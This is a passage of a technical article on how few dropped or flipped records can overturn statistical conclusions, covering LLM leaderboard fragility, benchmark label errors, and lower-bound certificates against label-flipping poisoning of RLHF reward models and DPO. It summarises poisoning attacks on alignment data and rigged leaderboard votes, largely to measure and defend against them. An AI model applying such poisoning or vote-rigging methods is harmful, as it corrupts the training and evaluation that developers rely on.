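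An ordinary standard error is the same noise divided by $\sqrt N$. If the ratio of signal to noise is 0.02, the result is two standard errors from zero with 10,000 records and twenty with a million. But the ratio is below 0.027 at both sample sizes, so the method predicts that dropping 1% of the records reverses the sign in either case. As with the earlier vote of 51,000 to 49,000, more data of the same kind wouldn't raise the share of records needed to overturn the result. Dropping so few records can reverse the sign even when the model is correct and there are no outliers.

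The formula also gives the right share for that vote. In a close two-way contest, every vote has nearly the same influence, so $\hat T_\alpha$ is about equal to $\alpha$. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02, so the predicted share is 2%, and dropping 2,000 of the winner's votes does produce a tie.

Claims that two things do *not* differ are less robust. To overturn one, an adversary only has to push the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and that distance shrinks as the dataset grows. If the influences are roughly normal, dropping the worst 1% of records should be enough to create a significant difference in any dataset larger than about 5,400 records. Almost any worst-case analysis will therefore overturn a leaderboard result that two models are "statistically tied" on a million votes.

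Broderick and colleagues advise claiming less about how far fragile results carry over to other populations, not throwing the results away. Some of the results they tested survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model. Its main case is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena.

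The conclusion they test is which models are in the top $k$. A group of $k$ models is the top $k$ when every member outscores every non-member, so with $M$ models there are at most $k(M-k)$ pairs to compare. The algorithm starts with the pair whose scores are closest, runs the four steps on the gap between them, and stops as soon as a refit reverses a pair. It may drop any vote, including votes between other models.

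Leaving aside ties, which count as half a win and half a loss, the influence of vote $n$ on the gap is

$$\psi_n=c^\top(X^\top VX)^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-\hat p_n).$$

The vector $x_n$ records which two models were compared, $y_n$ is 1 if the first one won, $\hat p_n$ is the fitted probability of that win, $c$ selects the pair whose gap is being tested, and the matrix in the middle accounts for how often the models have been compared. The last factor measures how surprising the result was. If the fit gives a strong model a 90% chance of winning, a loss has a surprise of 0.9 and a win only 0.1, so dropping the loss moves the scores nine times as far. The best votes to drop are therefore upsets. Flipping a vote always changes the last factor by 1, so a search for the best votes to flip can ignore how surprising they were.

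In Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes is enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. GPT-4-0125-preview lost one vote to Vicuna-13b, on a request for help with making Python classes installable through pip, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, on a student's request for C++ projects to put on a CV. Both winners are much smaller models far down the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which preview was originally first, but GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second, because dropping a model's losses raises its score. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred the GPT-4 answer each time and rated the difference as easy to see. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that users behind such votes may have mis-clicked or not paid attention,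 though nobody can know.

The full results cover seven sets of model comparisons and two sports. Vision Arena is a crowdsourced site for questions about images, Webdev Arena is one for web development, and Search Arena is one for models with search. MT-bench has 80 written questions, six models and expert human judges. The last column applies to rankings in which one model ranks below another only if their bootstrap confidence intervals don't overlap.

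| Ranking | Judge | Total votes or games | Dropped to change first place | Share | Dropped when ranks use intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | n/a | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
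| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | n/a | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | not reported |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Lower places in the ranking are no more robust. In the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, three votes are enough to swap fifth and sixth place, and one vote is enough to swap tenth and eleventh. Checking the robustness of first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

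Rankings from human judges aren't consistently more or less fragile than rankings from language models. First place is easier to overturn with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but with a language model as judge on MT-bench.

The paper attributes MT-bench's robustness to its expert judges and carefully written questions. Part of the difference from Chatbot Arena comes from the number of models. An average model takes part in a third of all votes on MT-bench, which has six models, but in less than 5% on Chatbot Arena, which has at least 45. Every vote the algorithm dropped involved at least one of the two models that changed places, and such votes are a much smaller share of the larger leaderboard. That could explain a factor of seven or eight. The shares of votes dropped differ by a factor of almost 800, so most of the difference must come from how close the leading models are and how consistently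 people judged them.

### Where the search goes wrong

All nine sets in the table reversed the ranking after a refit, so their sizes are proven upper bounds on the fewest votes needed, though smaller sets may exist. For Chatbot Arena, the only smaller possibility is a single vote, which could be checked by refitting the model once without each vote. For MT-bench, the true minimum could be well below 92. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe MT-bench as robust to dropping 1% of its votes, but their evidence is that a search found no set of that size that reversed the ranking, and they acknowledge that the method can miss fragile cases.

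Two papers use linear regression to work out how the approximation fails. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the effect of one record. The first-order formula understates this effect by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the record's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its explanatory variables are. The record with the largest true effect may therefore not be at the top of the sorted list.

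Correcting for leverage isn't enough, because effects don't add up. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of a record with leverage $h$, then dropping all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of dropping one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, that is 16 times. Each copy looks harmless because the other three hold the fitted line in place. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also prove that the opposite can happen, where dropping two records that each push the estimate in the desired direction achieves less than dropping one of them.

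Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) show in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that ordinary-looking data can trigger these failures. They scattered 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point a million units away along both axes, as a data-entry error might. The fitted slope became almost +1. Dropping the outlier restores the right sign, but selecting by influence score led to a different point being dropped. The outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was nearly zero, and a record with no residual has no first-order influence. In a second dataset, 10 of the 1,010 points formed a distant cluster, and dropping them changed the slope from 0.52 to −0.99. The approximation selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones and predicted that dropping them would not change the sign, and refitting without them did not change it.

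A simple remedy worked in all of their realistic tests. It computes the exact effect of dropping each record, drops the one with the largest effect, refits, and repeats. A stepwise version based on first-order influences still misses the stray point in the first dataset. In linear regression, the leverage correction gives the exact effects with little computation, so the procedure needs only one refit per dropped record. Most other models must be refitted without each record in turn at every step, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Even the exact version fails on some artificial datasets. Huang, Shen and colleagues didn't run the stepwise version on the leaderboards because they needed only one successful set to show fragility.

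It is uncertain how much of this carries over to votes. A vote can't be a million units away from the others, because its features are just the identities of two models. But a newly added model with a dozen votes could plausibly still cause problems, because each vote has a lot of leverage over that model's score and the votes can mask one another. The stepwise version seems worth the extra computation for such a model.

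Algorithms that also prove lower bounds exist for linear regression. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, lay a finite grid over the possible coefficients and solve a linear program at each grid point to find the least data that must be removed. The number of programs grows roughly like $P^{P/2}$ for $P$ variables, which is 16 for four variables and about ten trillion for twenty. Freund and Hopkins solve two special cases exactly, one of which is a regression on a yes-or-no treatment, equivalent to comparing the means of two groups. The adversary's best choice is always to drop the largest values from the higher group and the smallest from the lower group, so the algorithm only has to try different splits between the groups. For regressions with more variables, Freund and Hopkins use an optimization solver and still find large gaps between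 upper and lower bounds on some datasets. Rubinstein and Hopkins narrowed such gaps further, as in the growth-figures example. The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, so these algorithms don't apply to it directly, and none of the counts in the table has been proven to be the minimum.

### Is a fragile ranking just a near tie?

Two models with almost equal scores will change places after nearly any disturbance, so no elaborate search is needed to discover that. This objection holds for first place in Chatbot Arena. When Huang, Shen and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, a different model came first in 23 of 100 trials. Anyone who had looked at the confidence intervals would already have treated the top two as tied.

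The objection is weaker for the other leaderboards in the table. Dropping 1% of the records at random never changed the leader on any of them in 100 trials, although dropping between 9 and 61 well-chosen votes was enough on the crowdsourced ones. Chatbot Arena also stays fragile without the near tie. After every vote involving the runner-up is removed, dropping 38 more votes changes the leader. After the models in second to fifth place are all removed, it takes 63. The reported percentages, 0.07% and 0.1%, are shares of the original 57,477 votes. The shares of the remaining votes would be somewhat higher, but still small.

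Ranking models by confidence intervals does not reliably make a result harder to reverse. It raises the fewest records needed for a reversal from 2 to 29 for Chatbot Arena, still only 0.05% of the data, but lowers it from 61 to 25 for Search Arena. The number can fall because using intervals changes what counts as a reversal. Models with overlapping intervals can share first place, and any model joining or leaving that group counts as a reversal. A model whose interval just misses the leader's can join the group after a small change to the data, even though overtaking the leader would take a much larger one.

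Near ties on ordinary benchmarks show a similar pattern. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on half of each benchmark's questions, choosing those that least favour any one model family after adjusting for ability. Overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order. Random halves of the same length and difficulty reversed only 11% to 25% of those pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, both kinds of half reversed about a third. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence, because even a random choice of questions can reverse it, and a systematic choice usually does so more often.

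### Added votes and careless votes

Dropping votes tests how much a ranking depends on the votes already collected, but real threats to a public leaderboard mostly involve adding votes. Min and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Huang, Shen and colleagues, found that a few hundred rigged votes could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena when it had about 1.7 million votes (300 votes would be under 0.02%). Rigged votes can raise a target model's rank even in battles between other models. By contrast, Huang, Shen and colleagues found no small set of votes that would reverse the ranking of two models when dropped, unless the set included battles involving at least one of them.

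To first order, adding a vote changes the scores by as much as dropping the same vote, but in the opposite direction. A new loss for the leader against a weak opponent shifts the scores about as much as deleting an equally surprising loss by the runner-up. This suggests that a couple of well-placed false votes would also have changed the leader in the 57,477-vote snapshot. Placing those votes would be harder in practice, because the site chooses the pairings and hides the models' names. Neither measure is a strong defence on its own, since other researchers have shown that attackers can often work out which model wrote an answer. Those researchers also propose authentication, rate limits and detection of suspicious votes.

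Each careless vote does far less damage. As summarized by Huang, Shen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced 10% of votes with random ones, which is equivalent to flipping roughly 5%, and two models moved by up to five places. That took more than a thousand times as many records as the two dropped votes, for a change that sounds only somewhat larger. If carelessness affects all models equally, it shrinks every lead by about a tenth and reverses none of them on average, so movements of this size probably mean that many models had nearly equal scores to begin with.

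### Benchmarks scored item by item

Most safety benchmarks ask every model the same questions and score each on the share it gets right, rather than using votes between models. The breakdown point for comparing two models on such a test can be computed exactly.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, each with a reference label of harmful or not harmful. Model A classifies 340 correctly and model B 332, so A leads by 8. The conclusion being tested is that A does at least as well as B.

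Changing a reference label affects the lead only where the two models gave different answers. If A was right and B was wrong, changing the label to B's answer makes A wrong and B right, so A's lead falls by 2. If A leads by 8, four such changes produce a tie and a fifth puts B ahead. A lead of 8 guarantees at least eight prompts that A got right and B got wrong, so there are always enough to make five changes.

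Now suppose the models write free-form answers and a judge, human or automated, marks each response as safe or unsafe. One wrong verdict affects only one model's score and changes the lead by 1, so reversing the ranking takes nine wrong verdicts.

| What is wrong | Change in A's lead | Needed to put B ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 2 | 5 | 1.25% of 400 labels |
| Verdict on one response | 1 | 9 | 1.1% of 800 verdicts |
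| Prompt that should not be there | 1 | 9, if available | 2.25% of 400 prompts |

The last row needs the qualification because A might have beaten B on eight prompts and lost on none. Dropping those eight produces a tie, and dropping more prompts cannot put B ahead. In general, reversing a lead of $L$ items takes $\lfloor L/2\rfloor+1$ wrong labels or $L+1$ wrong verdicts.

These counts don't measure statistical significance. If A wins eight of the prompts on which the models differ and B wins none, a sign test gives $p=0.008$. If A wins 38 and B wins 30, the lead is the same but $p$ is about 0.4. Five wrong labels are enough to reverse the order in either case, even though the first result is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of prompts.

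With yes-or-no labels, an auditor checking whether A really leads can ignore every prompt on which the models agree. In the second case, that leaves 68 of the 400 labels to check. With verdicts, the auditor has to check all 800 responses, because a mistaken "safe" on any of them can affect the result.

### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

Northcutt and colleagues argued in 2021 that label errors in widely used test sets could destabilize rankings, and later audits keep finding such errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong that finds questions that unusually many models fail, has a language model explain what might be wrong, and sends those questions to human reviewers. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Revising one benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

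The 84% is the precision of the search and doesn't measure how common errors are. The researchers estimate that as many as one in twenty may be invalid, apparently meaning one in twenty questions. In the example above, 5% would be 20 wrong labels, four times the number needed for a reversal. But if those errors fell at random, they would reduce A's expected lead only from 8 to 7.2, by the same $1-2p$ rule that applies to random label flips. Errors that change rankings usually affect models differently. One benchmark had "$5" as its correct answer and marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong, which penalizes any model that tends to write amounts in words.

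Automated judges can also make errors that favour one model. If a safety judge is two percentage points more lenient towards A's style of refusal than towards B's, that accounts for A's whole lead, even if the judge is 95% accurate overall. The overall accuracy that a benchmark's documentation would normally give can't rule this out, and checking a sample by hand may not either. Suppose the judge errs on 5% of responses and a developer checks 200 of each model's 400. The difference between the judge's error rates on the two models will still be uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the lead. For a comparison this close, the developer has little alternative to reading all 800 responses.

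### Removing whole tasks and changing the settings

Many leaderboards average scores over tasks or datasets, so a natural unit to remove is a whole task. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, takes this approach with ten leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 on two of the leaderboards). A comparison counts as fragile if the model with the better average wins on 60% of tasks or fewer, if its lead is small relative to how much the lead varies between tasks, or if removing 20% of the tasks or fewer can reverse the order. By this standard, 39% of comparisons are fragile on the language benchmark HELM MMLU and 75% on a set of time-series forecasting tasks. Under the task-removal criterion alone, the fragile share ranges from 32% to 75%.

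Oh takes the 20% threshold from robust statistics, where it describes estimators facing arbitrary bad data, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to rankings. The number of removals it implies also depends on the leaderboard. With eight datasets, a comparison fails only if removing one dataset reverses it, whereas with the 57 subjects of MMLU, it fails if removing eleven subjects does.

Oh also reports that score gaps do not determine fragility. This is consistent with the leaderboard results and the 400-prompt example because Oh's analysis removes whole datasets instead of yes-or-no items. A yes-or-no item can contribute at most 1 to a lead, so the size of the lead determines how many items must be removed to reverse it, whereas a dataset can contribute any amount. Suppose A beats B by 20 points on one dataset and trails by 1 point on nine others. A leads by 1.1 points on average,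 and removing the first dataset reverses the order. If A had led by 1.1 points on each of the ten, no removal could reverse it. Changing the weights given to datasets can also change a ranking without removing anything. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that random weights for the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard changed its top model 38% of the time.

Evaluation settings can affect a ranking more than removing records does. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) ran 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the wording of the prompt, and whether the score came from the model's written answer or from the probabilities it assigned to each option. The top model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four models ranked first under at least one configuration,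 including one that ranked eleventh under the reference settings.

Under those reference settings, gemma4-31b leads the runner-up by about 177 questions. By the rule for labels, reversing that lead would take roughly 89 wrong answer keys, or 2.4% of the benchmark. The result therefore looks fairly safe from label errors, but some configurations put another model first with the labels unchanged. Of the four models that came first, two did so in just one configuration each, by one question and by three. The other two shared the remaining 24 configurations, with median leads of about 180 and 100 questions. A breakdown point for the labels therefore has to be reported with the configuration, just as one for a reward model has to be reported with the training recipe.

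Parupudi finds that, on average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models comes from questions on which at least one model's correctness changes with the configuration. The neighbours are practically tied on the remaining questions. This result is less informative than it looks, because only 75 to 158 questions per pair, or 2% to 4% of the benchmark, are stable for both models, which leaves little room for a gap. Some of the instability also comes from settings that an evaluator would probably question. A developer who saw a leading model score 31% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, would first suspect the scoring method.

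## Reward models: proving that a number of flips is not enough

None of the leaderboard counts came with a lower bound. To claim that 50 wrong labels could not change a reward model's preference, a developer needs a proven lower bound, called a certificate. No practical method provides one for a large language model trained in the ordinary way. Proofs exist for models that are linear in fixed features, such as a reward model made by freezing the language model and training only the final layer. A developer can also change the training procedure to make a proof possible, but the proof then covers only the changed procedure.

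### What a single flip can do

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out the effect of a flip on DPO with log-linear policies. Such a policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features with length at most 1 and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. Let $d_i$ again be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty (the $\tau$ of the earlier formulas). If the reference model has weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the loss on pair $i$ is

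$$-\log\sigma(z_i),\qquad z_i=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top d_i,$$

and its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\,d_i$. A flip changes the sign of both $d_i$ and $z_i$, so the gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,d_i$. The difference between the two is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,d_i+\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\,d_i=\beta\,d_i,$$

because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. The weights $\theta$ have dropped out. If the model already gives a label a probability of 88%, the pair pulls on the weights with 12% of its full strength before the flip and with 88% in the opposite direction afterwards. At a probability of 50% the two figures are 50% and 50%, and the total is the same. Two feature lists of length at most 1 differ by a vector of length at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$.

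### From one flip to a minimum number

Now take a particular target model with weights $\theta^\dagger$, and ask how many flips would make training produce it. Yang and colleagues add a small quadratic penalty to the summed loss, which guarantees that the gradient is zero at exactly one point, where training ends. On the clean data, the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ is some non-zero vector $g^\dagger$. The flips have to cancel it:

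$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta\,d_i=-g^\dagger .$$

A sum of $m$ vectors, each no longer than $2\beta$, cannot be longer than $2\beta m$. The number of flips must therefore satisfy

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 12, this gives a lower bound of 60 flips, or 0.6% of 10,000 pairs. The calculation takes one pass through the data and no search. If the attacker accepts a model where the gradient is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon$ replaces $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$.

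The earlier vote of 300 to 100 can be used to check the bound. In a reward model with a single feature that separates refusals from compliant answers, each flip shifts the gradient by exactly 1. At a score gap of zero, the 300 refusal labels contribute 150 to the gradient in one direction and the 100 compliance labels contribute 50 in the other, so the gradient has length 100. The bound is therefore at least 100 flips for a tie, which is exactly the number needed, because every record's gradient lies along the same line.

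The formula holds for losses summed over the dataset, but most training code reports the average. In the example, the averaged gradient would have length 0.0012, and dividing that by 0.2 would wrongly suggest that a single flip might be enough. A smaller $\beta$ reduces each flip's effect on the gradient, but the data's contribution to $g^\dagger$ contains the same factor $\beta$, so much of the apparent gain in robustness cancels.

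The summed gradient grows with the dataset, so ten times as many pairs of the same kind would give a length of about 120 and a minimum of about 600 flips, still 0.6% of the pairs. In 2025, Nika and colleagues proved something similar for attackers who add records instead of flipping labels. Yang and colleagues summarize the result as showing that the number of poisoned pairs needed to mislead offline RLHF (training on a fixed, previously collected dataset) grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

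The bound of 60 assumes that every flip has the greatest possible effect and points in exactly the right direction, which is not true of real flips. In one experiment with 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit, 35,256 pairs had identical features for both answers, so flipping them would have changed nothing. A developer can get a better bound by measuring how much of each $\beta d_i$ points along $-g^\dagger$, sorting the pairs from largest to smallest, and adding these amounts in order until the total reaches 12. If no pair contributes more than 0.05, for example, at least 240 flips are needed, rather than 60.

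Yang and colleagues improve the bound in another way, using the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two flips' effects. If that similarity is 0.5, their condition shows that 84 flips are not enough in the example. But just two nearly identical pairs can push the similarity close to 1, which removes the advantage, and a dataset of 10,000 pairs probably has some.

Finding the exact minimum number of flips is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. With a single feature, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total, a standard NP-hard problem. Yang and colleagues also propose two search methods and tested them by planting a known set of flips (7 among 50 pairs, or 10 among 401) and checking whether the methods recovered it. Those tests don't measure how many flips it would take to reverse a behaviour learned from a full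 dataset.

### The cheapest route to a given reward model

Different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to calculate the fewest flips that produce a given reward model. It starts with a reward model in which only the final layer is trained. Let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the first answer in pair $i$ minus those of the second, and let $w_i$ be the share of annotators who preferred the first. The fitted weights depend on the labels only through the sum $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$, which has one entry per feature, so any two labellings with the same sum give the same reward model.

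Suppose there is one feature, and its differences in four pairs are 1, 1, 1 and 3. Flipping only the fourth pair changes the sum by as much as flipping the first three, so an attack that seemed to need three flips needs only one.

In general, let $t$ be the sum that makes the target reward model the best fit. The cheapest relabelling solves

$$\min_{w'}\ \sum_i|w_i'-w_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i'\Delta_i=t,\qquad 0\le w_i'\le 1.$$

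This is a linear program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. It is much easier than the exact problem because it allows a label to change by a fraction, as if many annotators had judged each pair. Real flips are a special case of such changes, so the program's minimum is a lower bound on the true number of flips needed.

Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound that doesn't require solving the program. Let $\delta$ list the label changes in some known attack that reaches the target, and let $P\delta$ be the part of $\delta$ that affects the fitted model. Every other attack $\zeta$ that reaches the same model has the same effective part, so

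$$\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2=(P\delta)^\top\zeta\ \le\ \max_i|(P\delta)_i|\,\sum_i|\zeta_i| .$$

Dividing by the maximum gives a lower bound on the number of flips in any attack that reaches the target. In the four-pair example, $P\delta$ is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¾) and the bound is 0.75/0.75, or one flip, which is exact. On synthetic data the bound was less precise. The calculated minimum always lay between the bound and a simple upper estimate, but the upper estimate was three to four times the bound, about the same ratio as between 110 and 29 records in the growth-figures regression.

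How much cheaper an attack can become depends on the number of pairs per feature. With 4,096 features, a relabelling has to match 4,096 sums. If there are fewer pairs than features, there is usually only one way to do that and nothing to save. In the synthetic tests, savings appeared at about five pairs per feature. Kusaka and colleagues then took an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, and used their program to reduce the number of flips:

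| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Same, with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
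| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction grows steadily with the number of pairs per feature. At most, the flip rate falls from 5% to about 3.5%, which is still some 5,600 labels. On HH-RLHF, the attacks with fewer flips also lost between a fifth and a half of their effect, so part of the reduction came from weakening the attack. These results show that the original attack used more flips than necessary, but not how few would be enough to make answers longer.

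The loss of effect is unsurprising, because DPO trained the whole language model in these experiments, while the program treated the features as fixed. When the features are trained too, the network can represent the target reward in many ways, and a relabelling only has to work for one of them. In the worst case, the condition reduces from one equation per feature to a single equation, and the minimum number of flips can be far lower. Kusaka and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case but call it conservative. An attacker has no guarantee of producing the target reward either, since several reward models may fit the poisoned labels equally well, and which one training finds may depend on the starting point.

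### A behaviour is not a single target

The bounds of Yang and colleagues and of Kusaka and colleagues each concern a single target model. A developer usually wants a certificate for a conclusion such as "refusals score higher on average", which many different models would make false. Even if reaching one of those models takes at least 60 flips, reaching another might take only 15. A certificate for the conclusion therefore has to use the smallest number of flips needed to reach any model that makes it false.

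A lower bound on the number of flips has to hold for every target model that prefers compliance. Trying a thousand targets and reporting the lowest bound isn't enough, because another target could take fewer flips. An upper bound only requires reaching one such model.

Researchers also tend to choose distant targets. In the tests of Trim-K DPO, Yang and colleagues' target was the clean model's mirror image on the other side of the reference model. Reaching it would undo everything the clean model had learned from DPO. Reversing one preference should normally require a much smaller change.

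For linear models, the gradient identity gives a bound that covers all targets at once. Let $\mu$ be the smallest curvature of the summed loss in any direction. Flips shift the gradient but don't change the curvature, so $m$ flips can move the trained weights by at most $2\beta m/\mu$. Let $q$ be the average difference in features between refusals and compliant answers on the probe set. The conclusion holds as long as $\theta^\top q>0$, and the nearest weights at which it fails are $\theta^\top q/\lVert q\rVert$ away. If that distance is 1.5, $\beta=0.1$ and $\mu=2$, each flip moves the weights by at most 0.1, so a reversal takes at least 15 flips.

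$\mu$ is often tiny. With thousands of features, there is usually some combination that barely varies in the data, and in that direction little besides the quadratic penalty constrains the weights. The bound can then fall below one flip, so it can't rule out that a single flip is enough.

Richer features don't necessarily make a behaviour harder to reverse. Kusaka and colleagues prove that they never lower the number of flips needed to reach a given reward function, and suggest that models with more features are more robust. But richer features also create more reward functions that reverse the behaviour, and one of the new ones may take fewer flips to reach.

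### Letting small models vote

Developers can get a certificate that doesn't depend on linearity by splitting the dataset into disjoint parts, training a small reward model on each, and deciding the conclusion by a vote across the models. Each record belongs to only one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. Levine and Feizi introduced this method for image classifiers in 2020.

Suppose a developer trains 500 small models, and 380 of them score refusals higher on the probe set while 120 score compliance higher. Changing one vote narrows the lead of 260 by two. After 130 changes the vote is tied at 250 each, so no 130 flips can reverse the conclusion that at least half of the models prefer refusal. For a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the breakdown point is provably above 1.3%. The proof also holds for neural networks and for rewritten records, as long as the assignment to parts doesn't depend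 on a record's contents and the training is deterministic.

A developer can sometimes strengthen the certificate by checking whether any single flip changes a small model's vote. With 20 pairs in each part, it is feasible to flip every label in turn and retrain that part's model, which takes 10,000 short runs in all. If no single flip changes a vote, an attacker needs at least two flips to change each vote and at least 262 to reverse the result. If all of an annotator's labels go into the same part, the certificate counts corrupted annotators instead of labels, although 500 parts would require at least 500 annotators.

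However, each model sees very little data. If only 400 of the 10,000 pairs concern dangerous requests and the split is random, about 45% of the small models get none of them, so their votes on such requests depend on the pretrained network and the unrelated pairs. Using 50 parts would give each model eight relevant pairs on average, but even a unanimous vote would then certify only 25 flips. The certificate also covers only the vote, so it proves nothing about a single model that a developer trains on all the data and deploys.

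### Smoothing with random flips

Randomized smoothing also replaces a single model with a vote, but every model trains on the whole dataset. Before each run, the developer flips every label at random with probability $p$. The final verdict is the one that more than half of the runs would produce. The random flips partly hide deliberate ones, because a particular noisy dataset could have come from either the clean labels or the attacked ones. Changing one label makes any given noisy dataset at most $(1-p)/p$ times as likely. If the opposite verdict has probability $u$ before an attack, then after $m$ deliberate flips its probability is at most

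$$u\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m .$$

As long as this stays below one half, the verdict can't change. For the vote of 300 to 100, random flips at a rate of 40% reverse the result about 2% of the time. The formula then certifies seven flips, since $0.02\times1.5^7\approx0.34$ and an eighth flip takes it just above one half. A sharper version of the argument, which compares the full distributions of noisy labels, certifies about 25. Reversing the vote actually takes 101 flips. Smoothing certifies far fewer because the proof uses only the probability $u$ and ignores how the verdict depends on the labels.

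*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Rosenfeld and colleagues that applied smoothing to changed training labels in linear models. Smoothing suits linear models because they are quick to train, and estimating a probability as small as 2% takes hundreds of training runs. As with partitions, the certificate applies to the smoothed verdict, not to a model trained once on the original labels.

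### Attackers who watch the training

Most certificates assume that corruption happens before training starts. Bose and colleagues consider a system that learns continuously from its users, where an attacker can watch each update and use it to choose the next bad record. At each step, with probability $\epsilon$, the learner receives the attacker's record instead of a genuine one. The attacker can choose any features and label within a fixed size limit, so it can do much more than flip labels. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss, whatever strategy the attacker follows.

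The method was applied to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Only a linear reward was trained, using features from a pretrained BERT model. The certified loss depended strongly on the learning rate and regularization strength, and simulated attacks did more damage under the settings with poor certificates. Developers can therefore use the certificates to choose those settings before anyone attacks.

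The hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-\theta^\top z)$, connects a bound on loss to a breakdown point because it is never less than $1-\theta^\top z$. If $z$ is the refusal's features minus the compliant answer's on the probe set, and the certified average loss is below 1, then $\theta^\top z$ must be positive on average. Refusals would then provably score higher on average, and there would be no need to consider targets one at a time. The proof covers the average over a long run, not the model at any particular moment. Bose and colleagues did not test this use, and they leave deep networks to future work.

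### Trim-K and the price of a defence

Trim-K DPO, the defence that removes the $K$ pairs where a flip could do most harm, scores each pair by $s_i=\beta\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of the shift that a flip would cause. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest score. Yang and colleagues prove that with up to $K$ flips anywhere in the data, the averaged gradient in Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

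$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{n}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{n-K}.$$

The first fraction bounds the effect of losing clean pairs, and the second bounds the effect of flipped pairs that remain. Together with an estimate of curvature, these bounds limit how far the trained policy can be from the clean one. This limit can certify a behaviour only if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest model that reverses that behaviour. The guarantee doesn't hold if there are more than $K$ flips.

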